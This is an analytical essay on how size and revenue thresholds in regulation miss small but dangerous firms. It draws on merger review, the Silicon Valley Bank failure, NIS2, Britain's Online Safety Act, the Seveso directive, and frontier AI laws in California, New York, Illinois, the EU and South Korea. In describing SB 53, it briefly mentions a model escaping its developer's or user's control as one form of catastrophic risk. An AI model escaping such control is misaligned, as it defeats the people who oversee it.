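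The gap arises because the American rule tests both the price and the size of the parties in middle-sized deals. In 2022, the main price threshold was $101 million, but the purchase of a company with almost no sales or recorded assets did not have to be reported unless the price exceeded $404 million. Suppose that a large company bought a dialysis chain with $60 million in assets for $150 million that year, and a drug developer with $5 million in assets and no sales for $300 million. It would have had to report the dialysis deal but not the drug deal, although the drug developer cost twice as much.

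A price test with no condition on the target's size avoids this problem. The price reflects what the buyer expects to gain from the target's future earnings or from removing a competitor, so it can be high even when turnover is zero. In 2014 Facebook agreed to pay $19 billion for WhatsApp, a messaging service with about 450 million monthly users and 2013 revenue of about $10 million. The companies had to notify the American agencies because of the price, but the deal did not meet the EU's turnover thresholds. The European Commission reviewed it only because three member states could review it under their national rules and Facebook asked the Commission to take the case instead. The Commission approved the purchase.

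### Deal-value thresholds in Germany and Austria

The WhatsApp deal also did not meet Germany's turnover thresholds. In 2017 Germany added a deal-value threshold of €400 million, and Austria added one of €200 million. Both countries kept their turnover tests, so the new thresholds are an additional way for deals to qualify for review when the target has little revenue. The buyer or the companies together must still have substantial turnover.

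A deal's price covers the target's business worldwide, so unlike domestic turnover, it doesn't show whether the target is active in a particular country. A company with €20 million of sales in Germany clearly does business there, but one bought for €1 billion might have all its users and laboratories elsewhere. Both laws therefore also require the target to have significant activity in the country. The authorities can look at users or research sites, but the companies have to judge in advance how many users are enough. They may also have to value shares, earnouts and other payments whose worth depends on later events. A value threshold therefore loses some of the simplicity that makes it attractive.

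The requirement of local activity was decisive in an AI case. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, the developer of a chatbot called Pi, and paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology, but did not buy the company. In November 2024 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, concluded that the arrangement counted as a merger because Microsoft had in effect taken over Inflection's business. But the authority could not review it, because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany at the time. An expensive and technically important target can therefore fall outside the deal-value threshold in most countries that have one.

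The European Commission also regarded the arrangement as a merger, but Inflection's turnover was too low to meet the EU's thresholds. Several member states asked the Commission to examine it anyway, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on another merger in September 2024.

### Calling in smaller deals

That ruling concerned Illumina, an American maker of gene-sequencing machines, and Grail, a developer of blood tests for cancer that had no turnover in the EU. Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation lets member states refer a merger to the Commission if it affects trade between them and threatens to harm competition significantly. In March 2021 the Commission issued guidance that encouraged them to refer deals below their own national thresholds too. It accepted the Illumina case on this basis and prohibited the merger in 2022. The Court of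 Justice held that the Commission had no power to accept the case, because a member state can't refer a merger that its own law doesn't allow it to review. The Court stressed that companies must be able to predict whether a merger will face review.

Member states can still refer such mergers if their own law lets them call in deals below the thresholds. This call-in power works like a designation power but applies to a single deal instead of a company. Denmark, Ireland, Italy and Sweden have one. Italy used its power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company that makes software for managing AI chips, and the Commission approved the deal that December. France's competition authority has consulted on a framework for mergers below its thresholds, according to ICLE, a law and economics research center.

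A call-in power lets an authority review the purchase of a company with no revenue, without having to review the many small mergers that raise no concern. It also makes the law less predictable, as the Court's reasoning in the Illumina case suggests. A buyer may have to delay combining the businesses, or pay for legal advice, even when the authority would never have examined the deal.

Call-in powers also depend on the authority knowing about the deal. The American agencies have always been free to challenge mergers below the notification threshold, which is much like having a call-in power, but they almost never challenged such mergers in dialysis. A call-in power is therefore likely to work for purchases that make the news, such as those of WhatsApp and Grail, and to fail when a clinic buys the only other clinic in town.

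For deals of that kind, Wollmann suggests a short notification form that would cost the companies little. Some governments have recently moved toward wider notification. Washington, Colorado and California have adopted their own reporting requirements for mergers in all industries, and several other states have done so for health care. Australia, where notification used to be voluntary, made it mandatory in 2026.

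## Ways to reach small but dangerous firms

Besides giving merger authorities call-in powers, legislators have found ways to cover small but dangerous firms that size thresholds would miss in rules for banks, computer networks, websites and chemical plants. They can give an authority a designation power to bring a named firm into scope even if it is below the threshold. They can list functions that bring a firm into scope at any size, let risky features substitute for size, or weight a chemical plant's stock by how hazardous each substance is. They can also impose a general duty with no threshold.

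### Designating a bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to set stricter standards for bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards cover capital, liquid assets, stress tests and plans for winding up a company if it fails. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Fed apply any of the standards to a company with at least $100 billion. Under the U.S. Code, the Fed can do this "by order or rule," so it can apply a standard to one company or to a whole class. It must first decide that the standard would protect the country's financial stability or the company's soundness, and it must consider the company's riskiness, complexity and other traits.

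The Fed used the power for a whole class of companies in its October 2019 "tailoring rule," which applied a lighter version of the standards to those with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, unless their foreign business, short-term funding or other indicators of risk put them in a stricter category. In July 2018, it had also raised the threshold for supervision by its large-bank examiners from $50 billion to $100 billion.

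Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and passed $100 billion in assets in 2021. Most of its deposits were uninsured, and it had invested mainly in long-term securities that lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. California closed the bank on March 10, when its parent company had about $212 billion in assets.

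In a review published that April, the Federal Reserve compared the rules that applied to SVB with those that would have applied without the 2018 law and the rules that followed it:

| Requirement | With the changes | Without the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress | No requirement yet | Full requirement; SVB was about $14 billion short in February 2023 |
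| First stress test by the Fed | 2024 | 2020, then every year |
| SVB's own liquidity stress tests | Every quarter | Every month |
| Unrealized losses on securities available for sale | Left out of capital | Included, which would have cut capital by $1.9 billion |

The full liquidity requirement used to apply to companies with either $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB's foreign exposure passed $10 billion in 2020. The Fed notes that SVB might have kept its exposure below that threshold to avoid the requirement, which would have been a case of bunching.

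It is hard to say whether the old rules would have saved the bank. Another $14 billion in liquid assets would have covered about a third of the withdrawals on March 9 and a tenth of what managers expected over the two days. The better argument for the rules is that they would have exposed the problem earlier. SVB would have had to publish its liquidity position every quarter, and by the Fed's estimates it fell short of the full requirement every month from March 2022. Investors and managers could have responded while there was still time to raise money calmly.

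The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review lists three causes besides the weaker rules:

- SVB's directors and managers failed to manage its risks. They removed hedges that would have protected it against rising interest rates. When its models showed too much risk in April 2022, they changed the models' assumptions.
- Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. The hours of supervision they scheduled fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020.
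- Supervisors were slow to act on the problems they did find. SVB had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Fed had spent more than seven months preparing an agreement on its risk management and never delivered it.

The Fed could have ordered stricter standards for SVB alone once the bank passed $100 billion, but the review describes no such order. Supervisors did not want to appear to impose large-bank standards early, given the direction of policy at the time. In interviews, staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Even the standards that applied automatically came late, because the rules gave growing banks long transition periods. SVB did not have to run its liquidity stress tests until July 2022, and it then failed them repeatedly.

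Starling, a consulting firm hired by the Fed, disputes part of this account in a newer review. Vice Chair Michelle Bowman outlined the review's preliminary findings in September 2026. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. It attributed their delay partly to a culture in which staff thought it safer not to act unless they were certain, and said the 2018 changes had not caused the delay. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to "rewrite history." Senators had already questioned Starling's ties to Randal Quarles, who led the loosening of the rules, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). They also pointed out that Bowman had voted for the loosening.

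Starling's finding is about why supervisors delayed, so it does not contradict the comparison of the rules. The two reviews also agree on what matters most for a designation power, which is that by March 2022 SVB was well above $100 billion and the Fed had the legal authority and most of the information it needed, but did not act in time.

A designation power also covers only the kind of actor that the law describes. Signature Bank, which failed two days after SVB, had no holding company. Most of the stricter standards therefore did not apply to it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* explains, and neither did the Fed's discretion over holding companies.

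The Fed may soon rely more on supervisors' discretion. In October 2026, Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman said the Fed would consider adjusting fixed-dollar asset thresholds for inflation and economic growth, with further adjustments every five years, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). The plan was still under consideration on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. If the thresholds rise, some banks would fall below them, and supervisors would have to identify the risky ones themselves.

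### Listing critical functions

The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive (NIS2) covers many small firms without an authority having to designate them. It generally applies to medium-sized and larger organizations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. The compliance guide *NIS2 Directive* counts 18 sectors and puts the threshold at 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. Covered organizations must manage their cybersecurity risks and give a first warning of any significant incident within 24 hours.

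Article 2 of the European Union's *EU Directive on Cybersecurity* (2022) removes the size condition for several groups, including:

- Providers of public communications networks and services, of domain-name services, and of trust services such as electronic signatures, as well as the registries that run top-level domains such as .fr
- The only provider in a member state of a service that is essential to critical social or economic activities
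- Organizations whose disruption could have a significant impact on public safety, security or health

Suppose six people run the registry for a small country's internet domain. Their revenue may be tiny, but every website with an address in that domain depends on them. A revenue threshold would exempt the registry, but NIS2 covers it because of what it does.

A registry can tell from its own business that the directive applies, but a sole provider also has to know whether anyone else offers the same service. Suppose two data-center companies with 20 employees each are the only ones in a member state that can host hospital records. If one closes, the other comes into scope, even though its staff, revenue and equipment have not changed. This is sensible, because hospitals no longer have an alternative, but the surviving company may not realize that its duties have changed. The test of significant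 impact is even harder to apply, because someone has to judge what a disruption would do. This part of the list therefore works more like a designation power.

Size still helps determine the tier. *Sectors in Scope*, a summary from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, puts top-level domain registries in the stricter "essential" tier whatever their size, but includes providers of communications networks in that tier only if they are medium-sized or large. The directive still covers small network providers but doesn't automatically place them in the stricter tier.

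The exceptions apply only to types of organization listed in the directive's two annexes. A small firm with a new and critical function is not covered until legislators add its type to them, much like ammonium nitrate under OSHA's standard. A list of functions works best where the critical functions are few, stable and easy to name, as they are in the domain-name system.

### Features as an alternative to size

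Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires all the services it regulates to protect users from illegal content and, where relevant, to protect children from harm. A small proportion of services will have additional duties because they meet thresholds set by the government, according to *Categorisation research and advice* by Ofcom, which enforces the Act. Services in Category 1, for example, must give adults more control over what they see.

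The bill originally tied Category 1 to both a service's number of users and its functions. Requiring both would have left out small sites that do serious harm, such as forums that encourage suicide. Parliament changed the wording so that the government could use either size or functions. According to *Background briefing*, a critical note written for a later House of Lords debate, the change was meant to let Ofcom include services because of their risk as well as their size.

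The government did not use this option. Under its 2025 regulations, a service is in Category 1 if it automatically recommends content and has more than 34 million British users. The threshold drops to 7 million if the service also lets people forward or share what others post. Small forums are therefore excluded from Category 1, even if their content is dangerous.

In the Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023 (Category 1, Category 2A and Category 2B Threshold* (2025), the minister said the government had looked for a workable way to include small but risky services and had not found one. A broader condition might have brought in hundreds of small, low-risk services. She also said that the Act did not let the government delegate the decision to Ofcom or coroners. According to Ofcom's published answers to common questions, the law also required the minister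 to consider, for Category 1, how easily, quickly and widely a service spreads content, and allowed thresholds based only on user numbers and a service's functions or other characteristics.

A forum where users encourage suicide may have the same functions as one where they exchange gardening advice, such as posts, replies and private messages. The danger comes from what users write, so a condition based on functions alone would cover both forums or neither.

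Critics answer that Parliament had already settled the matter. *Background briefing* says that Ofcom's advice, on which the government based its thresholds, did not follow Parliament's intention. An earlier note, *Categorisation of services in the Online Safety Act*, explains that after the government removed broader protections for adults from the bill in 2022, the duties on categorized services were the only remaining way to give adults additional protection. Figueiredo (2025) reported in *Platforms see UK Online Safety Act risk categories win lawmakers' approval* that members of Parliament approved the thresholds in February 2025 but protested that small, high-risk platforms would escape the strictest duties.

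The critics are probably right about what Parliament wanted. But Parliament changed the trigger for Category 1 without changing the criterion, which was still the spread of content, and a small forum doesn't spread content far. It is also unclear how much the extra duties would achieve at the worst sites. Tools that let adults filter out posts about suicide do little on a forum whose members came to read such posts. The duties on illegal content matter more there, and they apply to small services too.

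The thresholds may also be too broad. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged them in court because they might put an online encyclopedia in the same category as the largest social networks. The High Court dismissed the challenge in August 2025 but left room for a later one, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *High Court Dismisses Wikimedia's Challenge To Online Safety Act Thresholds* (2025).

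The categories have also taken a long time to put into practice. The register of categorized services was still unpublished as of Ofcom's *Categorisation Impact Assessment Statement of Reasons*, dated June 30, 2026, nearly three years after the Act became law. By August, Ofcom had named services, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, which also reported that the government and others had criticized the regulator for its delay in completing the system.

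### Weighting chemicals by hazard

The EU's Seveso directive sets rules for sites that store dangerous substances. Each substance has two quantity thresholds, one for a lower tier of duties and a higher one for an upper tier. The definitions on the legal database LawPlayer also refer to a summation rule, which covers sites that hold several substances, each below its own threshold.

Suppose that a site holds q₁ metric tons of one substance with a threshold of Q₁, q₂ tons of another with a threshold of Q₂, and so on. The site comes into scope if:

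q₁ ÷ Q₁ + q₂ ÷ Q₂ + … ≥ 1

For a site with 6 tons of chlorine and 25 tons of anhydrous ammonia, the calculation is:

| Substance | Stock | Lower-tier threshold | Fraction | Upper-tier threshold | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 6 tons | 10 tons | 0.60 | 25 tons | 0.24 |
| Ammonia | 25 tons | 50 tons | 0.50 | 200 tons | 0.125 |
| Total | | | 1.10 | | 0.365 |

Neither the chlorine nor the ammonia reaches its own threshold, but together they put the site in the lower tier. Operators calculate separate sums for health, physical and environmental hazards, so they do not count a toxic gas together with a substance that is only flammable. Chlorine and ammonia are both toxic to inhale, so they belong in the same sum.

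The lower a substance's threshold, the more each ton counts. A ton of chlorine counts five times as much as a ton of ammonia, and a ton of hydrogen sulfide, with a lower-tier threshold of 5 tons, counts ten times as much. Without the summation rule, an operator could store 9 tons of chlorine, 49 of ammonia and 4 of hydrogen sulfide and stay outside the directive. With the rule, these stocks total 2.68 and the directive applies. The operator could still avoid it by dividing the stock between separate sites, as Titan Coal did with its two-acre mines, but this would have some benefit because smaller stocks at separate sites limit the damage that one accident can do.

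The directive deals with unlisted substances better than OSHA's standard did. It sets thresholds for classes of hazard as well as for named chemicals. If a substance has no official classification but could cause a similar accident, the operator must provisionally treat it like the closest class or named substance.

Hazard weights still miss some dangerous sites. West Fertilizer had about 15 tons of ammonia and at most 54 tons of ammonium nitrate. The directive's lower-tier threshold for ordinary fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate is 1,250 tons, so West's total would have been about 0.35. Using the 350-ton threshold for the purer technical grade would have raised it only to 0.46. West would have been in scope only if its ammonium nitrate had counted as off-specification material, which has a 10-ton threshold. The weights reflect how dangerous a ton of each substance usually is, but don't account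 for storage in a wooden warehouse or people living nearby.

### A duty with no threshold

Since 1990, section 112(r)(1) of the US Clean Air Act has imposed a general duty on anyone who produces, processes, handles or stores an extremely hazardous substance at a fixed site. The operator must identify the hazards of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the consequences of any release. The duty applies regardless of quantity and covers substances that are not on the EPA's list.

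The duty applied to West's ammonia and arguably to its ammonium nitrate, but it did not prevent the explosion. It does not specify safeguards, so a small retailer has to work out for itself what a safe facility requires. It also does not require operators to report their stocks, so inspectors may not know which sites to visit. A general duty is more useful after an accident, or once an inspector has found a problem, because the operator can't defend itself by saying its stock was below a threshold.

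### Comparing the devices

| Device | Speed | Legal certainty | Information needed | Dependence on an authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation power | Fast once the authority decides | Low for firms below the threshold | The authority must know about those firms | Very high |
| List of functions | Immediate for listed functions, slow for new ones | High for named functions, lower for tests of impact | Legislators must know which functions are critical | Low for named functions |
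| Alternative criteria | Immediate once the criteria exist | High if the criteria are precise | Features that separate dangerous firms from harmless ones | High until the authority sets the criteria |
| Hazard-weighted quantity | Immediate when stocks pass the threshold | High | Hazard data for each substance and accurate stock records | Low for scope |
| General duty | Immediate for firms of any size | Low, because firms must judge what is enough | Each firm must assess its own hazards | Low for scope, high for enforcement |

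Of these devices, only a designation power lets an authority deal with a single dangerous firm that nobody foresaw, without writing a new rule. The EU AI Act includes one for AI models. But this power can fail if the authority lacks information, as with small American mergers, or lacks the will to act. The Fed had examiners inside SVB and monthly liquidity reports from January 2022, so better reporting alone would not have solved its problem.

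A legislature can depend less on a regulator's willingness to act by applying the rules by default and letting the regulator grant exemptions. Under the 2018 law, the Fed had to justify applying a standard to a bank with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. If Congress had instead kept the standards in force from $50 billion and let the Fed exempt safe banks by written order, a hesitant Fed would have left SVB under the stricter rules. Harmless banks would have paid more, because they would have had to comply until the Fed exempted them.

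Automatic rules avoid this problem but rely on what legislators knew when they wrote them. Legislators could set Seveso's weights because chemists can measure how dangerous a ton of each substance is, but there is no such measure for online forums. In Britain, a designation power would probably have worked better than searching for the right features, since Ofcom could have named one suicide forum without writing a condition that also covered hundreds of harmless sites. Parliament would have had to give Ofcom that power explicitly, along with a test that a forum's owner could challenge in court.

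## Revenue thresholds in AI laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most advanced AI models that places its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027. All three apply only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, so high revenue alone does not bring a company under them. Developers that meet the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold have only basic duties. The EU and South Korea base the thresholds for their main safety duties on training compute instead of revenue.

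### From training cost to revenue in California

SB 1047 had no revenue threshold. Its thresholds were based on training compute and training cost, so it could have applied to a developer with no sales. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a stricter version of SB 53. Developers would have needed a safety protocol before training, the ability to shut a model down, and outside audits. A new state board could have changed which models the law covered.

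In his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom objected that the bill dealt only with the largest and most expensive models. He warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous." SB 53, which he signed on September 29, 2025, doesn't meet this objection, because it keeps the training compute threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue threshold.

SB 53 went through three versions in two months:

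| Version (2025) | Who had duties | Who could change the definition |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Every developer above 10^26 operations | The Attorney General, by regulation |
| July 16, with committee amendments | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | The Attorney General, by regulation |
| September 5, later enacted | Every developer above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

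The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the $100 million threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups," according to its July 16 analysis, *SB 53* (2025). A second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), dated September 11, describes the later changes as a response to opponents' concerns. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The bill's opponents included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group. Anthropic supported it.

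The committee also argues, as a matter of principle, that better-resourced developers should have stricter duties while all frontier developers keep some basic ones. This version of the fixed-cost argument supports a lighter tier for developers that can't afford the full duties, but it isn't evidence that their models are safer.

The September changes moved developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million from the full duties to the basic ones. But they also applied the basic duties to developers with revenue below $100 million, which would have had no duties under the July amendments.

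The findings in the California Legislature's enacted *SB 53* (2025) describe its aim as watching the most advanced systems without burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier." The revenue threshold measures only a company's size, so a small company at the frontier also gets the lighter duties. The findings also state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in the future "pose significant catastrophic risk," and that California may then need more legislation. Legislators therefore knew about the gap and decided to leave it for later.

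The Attorney General's power that California dropped was limited. The July bill would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definition every year, for example by lowering the compute threshold or replacing it with another measure. But it prohibited the Attorney General from bringing in less well-resourced developers, or those far behind the frontier, without a new law, so the power could not have been used to designate small but dangerous firms. The bill did require the Attorney General to report promptly to the Legislature, with a proposal, on finding that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, and the enacted law has no equivalent duty.

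### How SB 53 measures a developer

The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other major modification that the developer makes to an existing model. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 3 × 10^25 to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the developer is in scope. Planned compute counts too, so a developer can have duties from the first day of training. Companies that only use or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains this exclusion for New York's matching definition.

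Revenue from every line of business and from affiliates counts. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is under its control, or has the same controlling owner. A lab with $20 million in revenue that trains a model above the compute threshold is a large frontier developer if a retailer with $3 billion in revenue controls it, even though the retailer sells no AI. If the retailer instead owns 20 percent of the shares and has no control, the lab stays in the basic tier. SB 53 doesn't say how large a stake amounts to control, so some cases in between will be hard to decide.

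Investment does not count as revenue, so the same lab could raise $5 billion from shareholders without changing tier. If a developer's revenue falls from $550 million to $450 million, it moves down a tier and the stricter duties stop applying to it the following January, even if millions of people still use its models.

### The two tiers of SB 53

SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

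| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers must also |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | No duty | Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework," and review it every year |
| Report on each new model | Publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | Summarize assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
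| Models used inside the company | No regular report | Send the state a summary of any risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
| Public statements | Avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Avoid materially misleading statements about following the framework |
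| Employees | Let safety staff report dangers and violations without retaliation, and tell them their rights | Provide an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who used it |
| Civil penalties | None in SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |

The main difference between the tiers is the framework, in which a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer, not the state, sets these standards, and it can face a penalty for breaking them.

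Many summaries of this kind of law leave out the basic tier. The law firm Akerman wrote that Illinois's law, which has the same structure, applies only to large frontier developers, "perhaps a dozen companies," and that everyone else is exempt. Andrews wrote in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that New York's law covers companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Both statements contradict the text of the laws, which impose several duties on every frontier developer.

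The summaries are more accurate about enforcement. SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. If a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue conceals a fatal incident, it breaks the law, but the Attorney General can't seek a penalty under that clause. The rules on retaliation are stronger, because an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size, and a court can order the developer to stop retaliating and award the employee's legal fees. Other laws may also apply, since SB 53 doesn't replace existing duties. Even so, most of the basic tier relies on companies obeying it voluntarily.

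A small developer that complied fully would still tell the state little about how dangerous its models are. None of the seven items in its report concerns safety tests. It has to publish the report only when it makes a model available to others, so a developer that keeps a powerful model for its own use doesn't have to publish one. SB 53 also doesn't require frontier developers to register, so California may not know which developers are in the basic tier.

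Incident reports fill only part of this gap. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer has to report the theft only once it has led to death, injury or a catastrophe. The July bill would have required developers to report any unauthorized access to the weights. The new whistleblower protection covers only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, and a lab with fifteen people may have no such employee. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees.

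### The yearly review

By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to consider how simple the test for coverage is, whether developers can tell in advance if they will be covered, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. It must also consult academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, and look at thresholds in federal and international rules. The recommendations go to the Legislature, which doesn't have to act on them.

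The revenue threshold is simple but does less well on the other two tests. A developer that starts training in the autumn may not know its tier when it releases the model the following spring, because its revenue for the year isn't final. Outsiders can read a listed company's accounts, but private American companies generally don't have to publish theirs.

For the upper tier, the department must consider how to define "large frontier developer" to cover "well-resourced" frontier developers. A company with billions of dollars in investment and few customers is well-resourced by any ordinary meaning, so the department could recommend a test based on spending or funding without departing from the law's purpose. The committee also expected that the department could propose criteria based on what models can do. But a small team that built a dangerous model cheaply would not be well-resourced,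 so the Legislature would have to change the upper tier's purpose to include it.

### New York's change of measure

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally based its threshold on training inputs. According to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*, it defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, or as a model distilled from one of these. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another and usually needs much less compute. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the threshold for a distilled model was $5 million in compute costs, and a "large developer" was one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

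Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, after legislative leaders agreed to replace these thresholds with one of $500 million in revenue (Loring, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act*). Andrews attributes the final version's weaker requirements to a clash between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

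Morrison Foerster says the change narrows the group of large developers, but in principle it can also widen it. A lab that has spent $300 million on training frontier models and has $20 million in revenue would have been a large developer under the first version, but is in the basic tier under the amended one. If compute gets cheaper, an established company with $10 billion in revenue could train its only model above 10^26 operations for $60 million. The first version would not have covered that model, but the amended act would make the company a large frontier developer. The amendment favors companies that spend heavily before they sell much, and revenue is the worst guide to capability for those companies.

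The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, also has no separate provision for distilled models. The loss was limited because a company that had spent only $6 million distilling a model would not have reached the $100 million total that the first version required for a large developer.

New York's two tiers otherwise resemble California's, though the act has no whistleblower provisions and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Every two years, large developers must also file a disclosure statement that includes their main owners, and they must share the cost of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office will publish a list of the developers that file, which won't include those below $500 million in revenue. As in California, the act's penalties for failing to report an incident or publish a document apply only to large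 developers.

Unlike California's agencies, the office can make rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would improve safety and transparency. The clause granting this power doesn't limit it to large developers. The office can't move a small developer into the upper tier, but it might be able to require all frontier developers to publish the results of their safety tests. The extent of this power is uncertain because the clause is about implementing the act, and a small developer could argue in court that the Legislature deliberately chose not to impose such duties on it.

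### Audits in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's and New York's laws. It differs mainly by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance.

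The tiers will differ less in 2027 than later, because the audits and the duty to publish a framework don't start until January 1, 2028. The basic report on each new model has no such delay. From the start of 2027, large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs. If a developer first passes $500 million in revenue after the audits have begun, the audit requirement applies 90 days later.

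Illinois's audit requirement makes it more important to get the threshold right. California requires a developer just above $500 million in revenue, but not one just below, to publish its own account of how it manages risk. In Illinois, an outside auditor will also check the larger developer's account. The auditor can read unredacted documents and assess internal controls, which could reveal problems that the company would not report. The basic tier has no substitute for the audit. The Illinois law's penalty clause has the same gap as those in the other two laws.

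The three states' agreement on $500 million is weak evidence that the figure is right, because New York adopted it to match California and Illinois modeled its law on the other two. None of the three laws adjusts the figure for inflation, whereas the thresholds for produce farms are adjusted.

The basic tier will probably grow. Analysts expect about 30 models to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Some of these models will come from the same few companies. But if training at this scale gets cheaper, companies with less revenue will be able to afford it, and more of the models these laws cover will come from developers with only the basic duties.

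### Compute thresholds in South Korea and the EU

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses revenue for a different purpose. A foreign AI company with no office in the country must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of three thresholds set by decree:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the preceding year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the preceding year
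- an average of at least 1 million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of that year

Meeting either threshold is enough, so a free service with many users can qualify without any revenue. The duties to assess and reduce safety risks apply only to systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. This division makes sense because sales and user numbers show whether a foreign company does enough business to justify having someone the government can contact, while training compute is a closer proxy for what its system can do.

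The EU AI Act bases its strictest duties for general-purpose models on systemic risk, not revenue. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. All developers of general-purpose models have documentation and copyright duties, though the act relaxes some of the documentation requirements for free, open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Open-source models are not exempt from these additional duties.

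The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII of the act include parameter count, dataset size, benchmark results, and number of users. The act presumes a high impact on the market if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but a model with few users can still qualify because of its capabilities.

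The American state laws lack this power. It suits the case Newsom described, in which a small model is as dangerous as a large one. The panel's warnings could also help with the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, where regulators' staff waited for more evidence before acting. But the panel can warn the Commission only about models it knows of, and the Commission still has to decide to act.

Revenue does affect the fines. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a developer with no revenue can face a substantial fine. SB 53, by contrast, has no civil penalty for a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less.

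### The laws side by side

| Law | Threshold | Period | What counts | Duties below | Duties above | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost | The model's training | The model's compute and cost | None for developers | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, audits | A state board |
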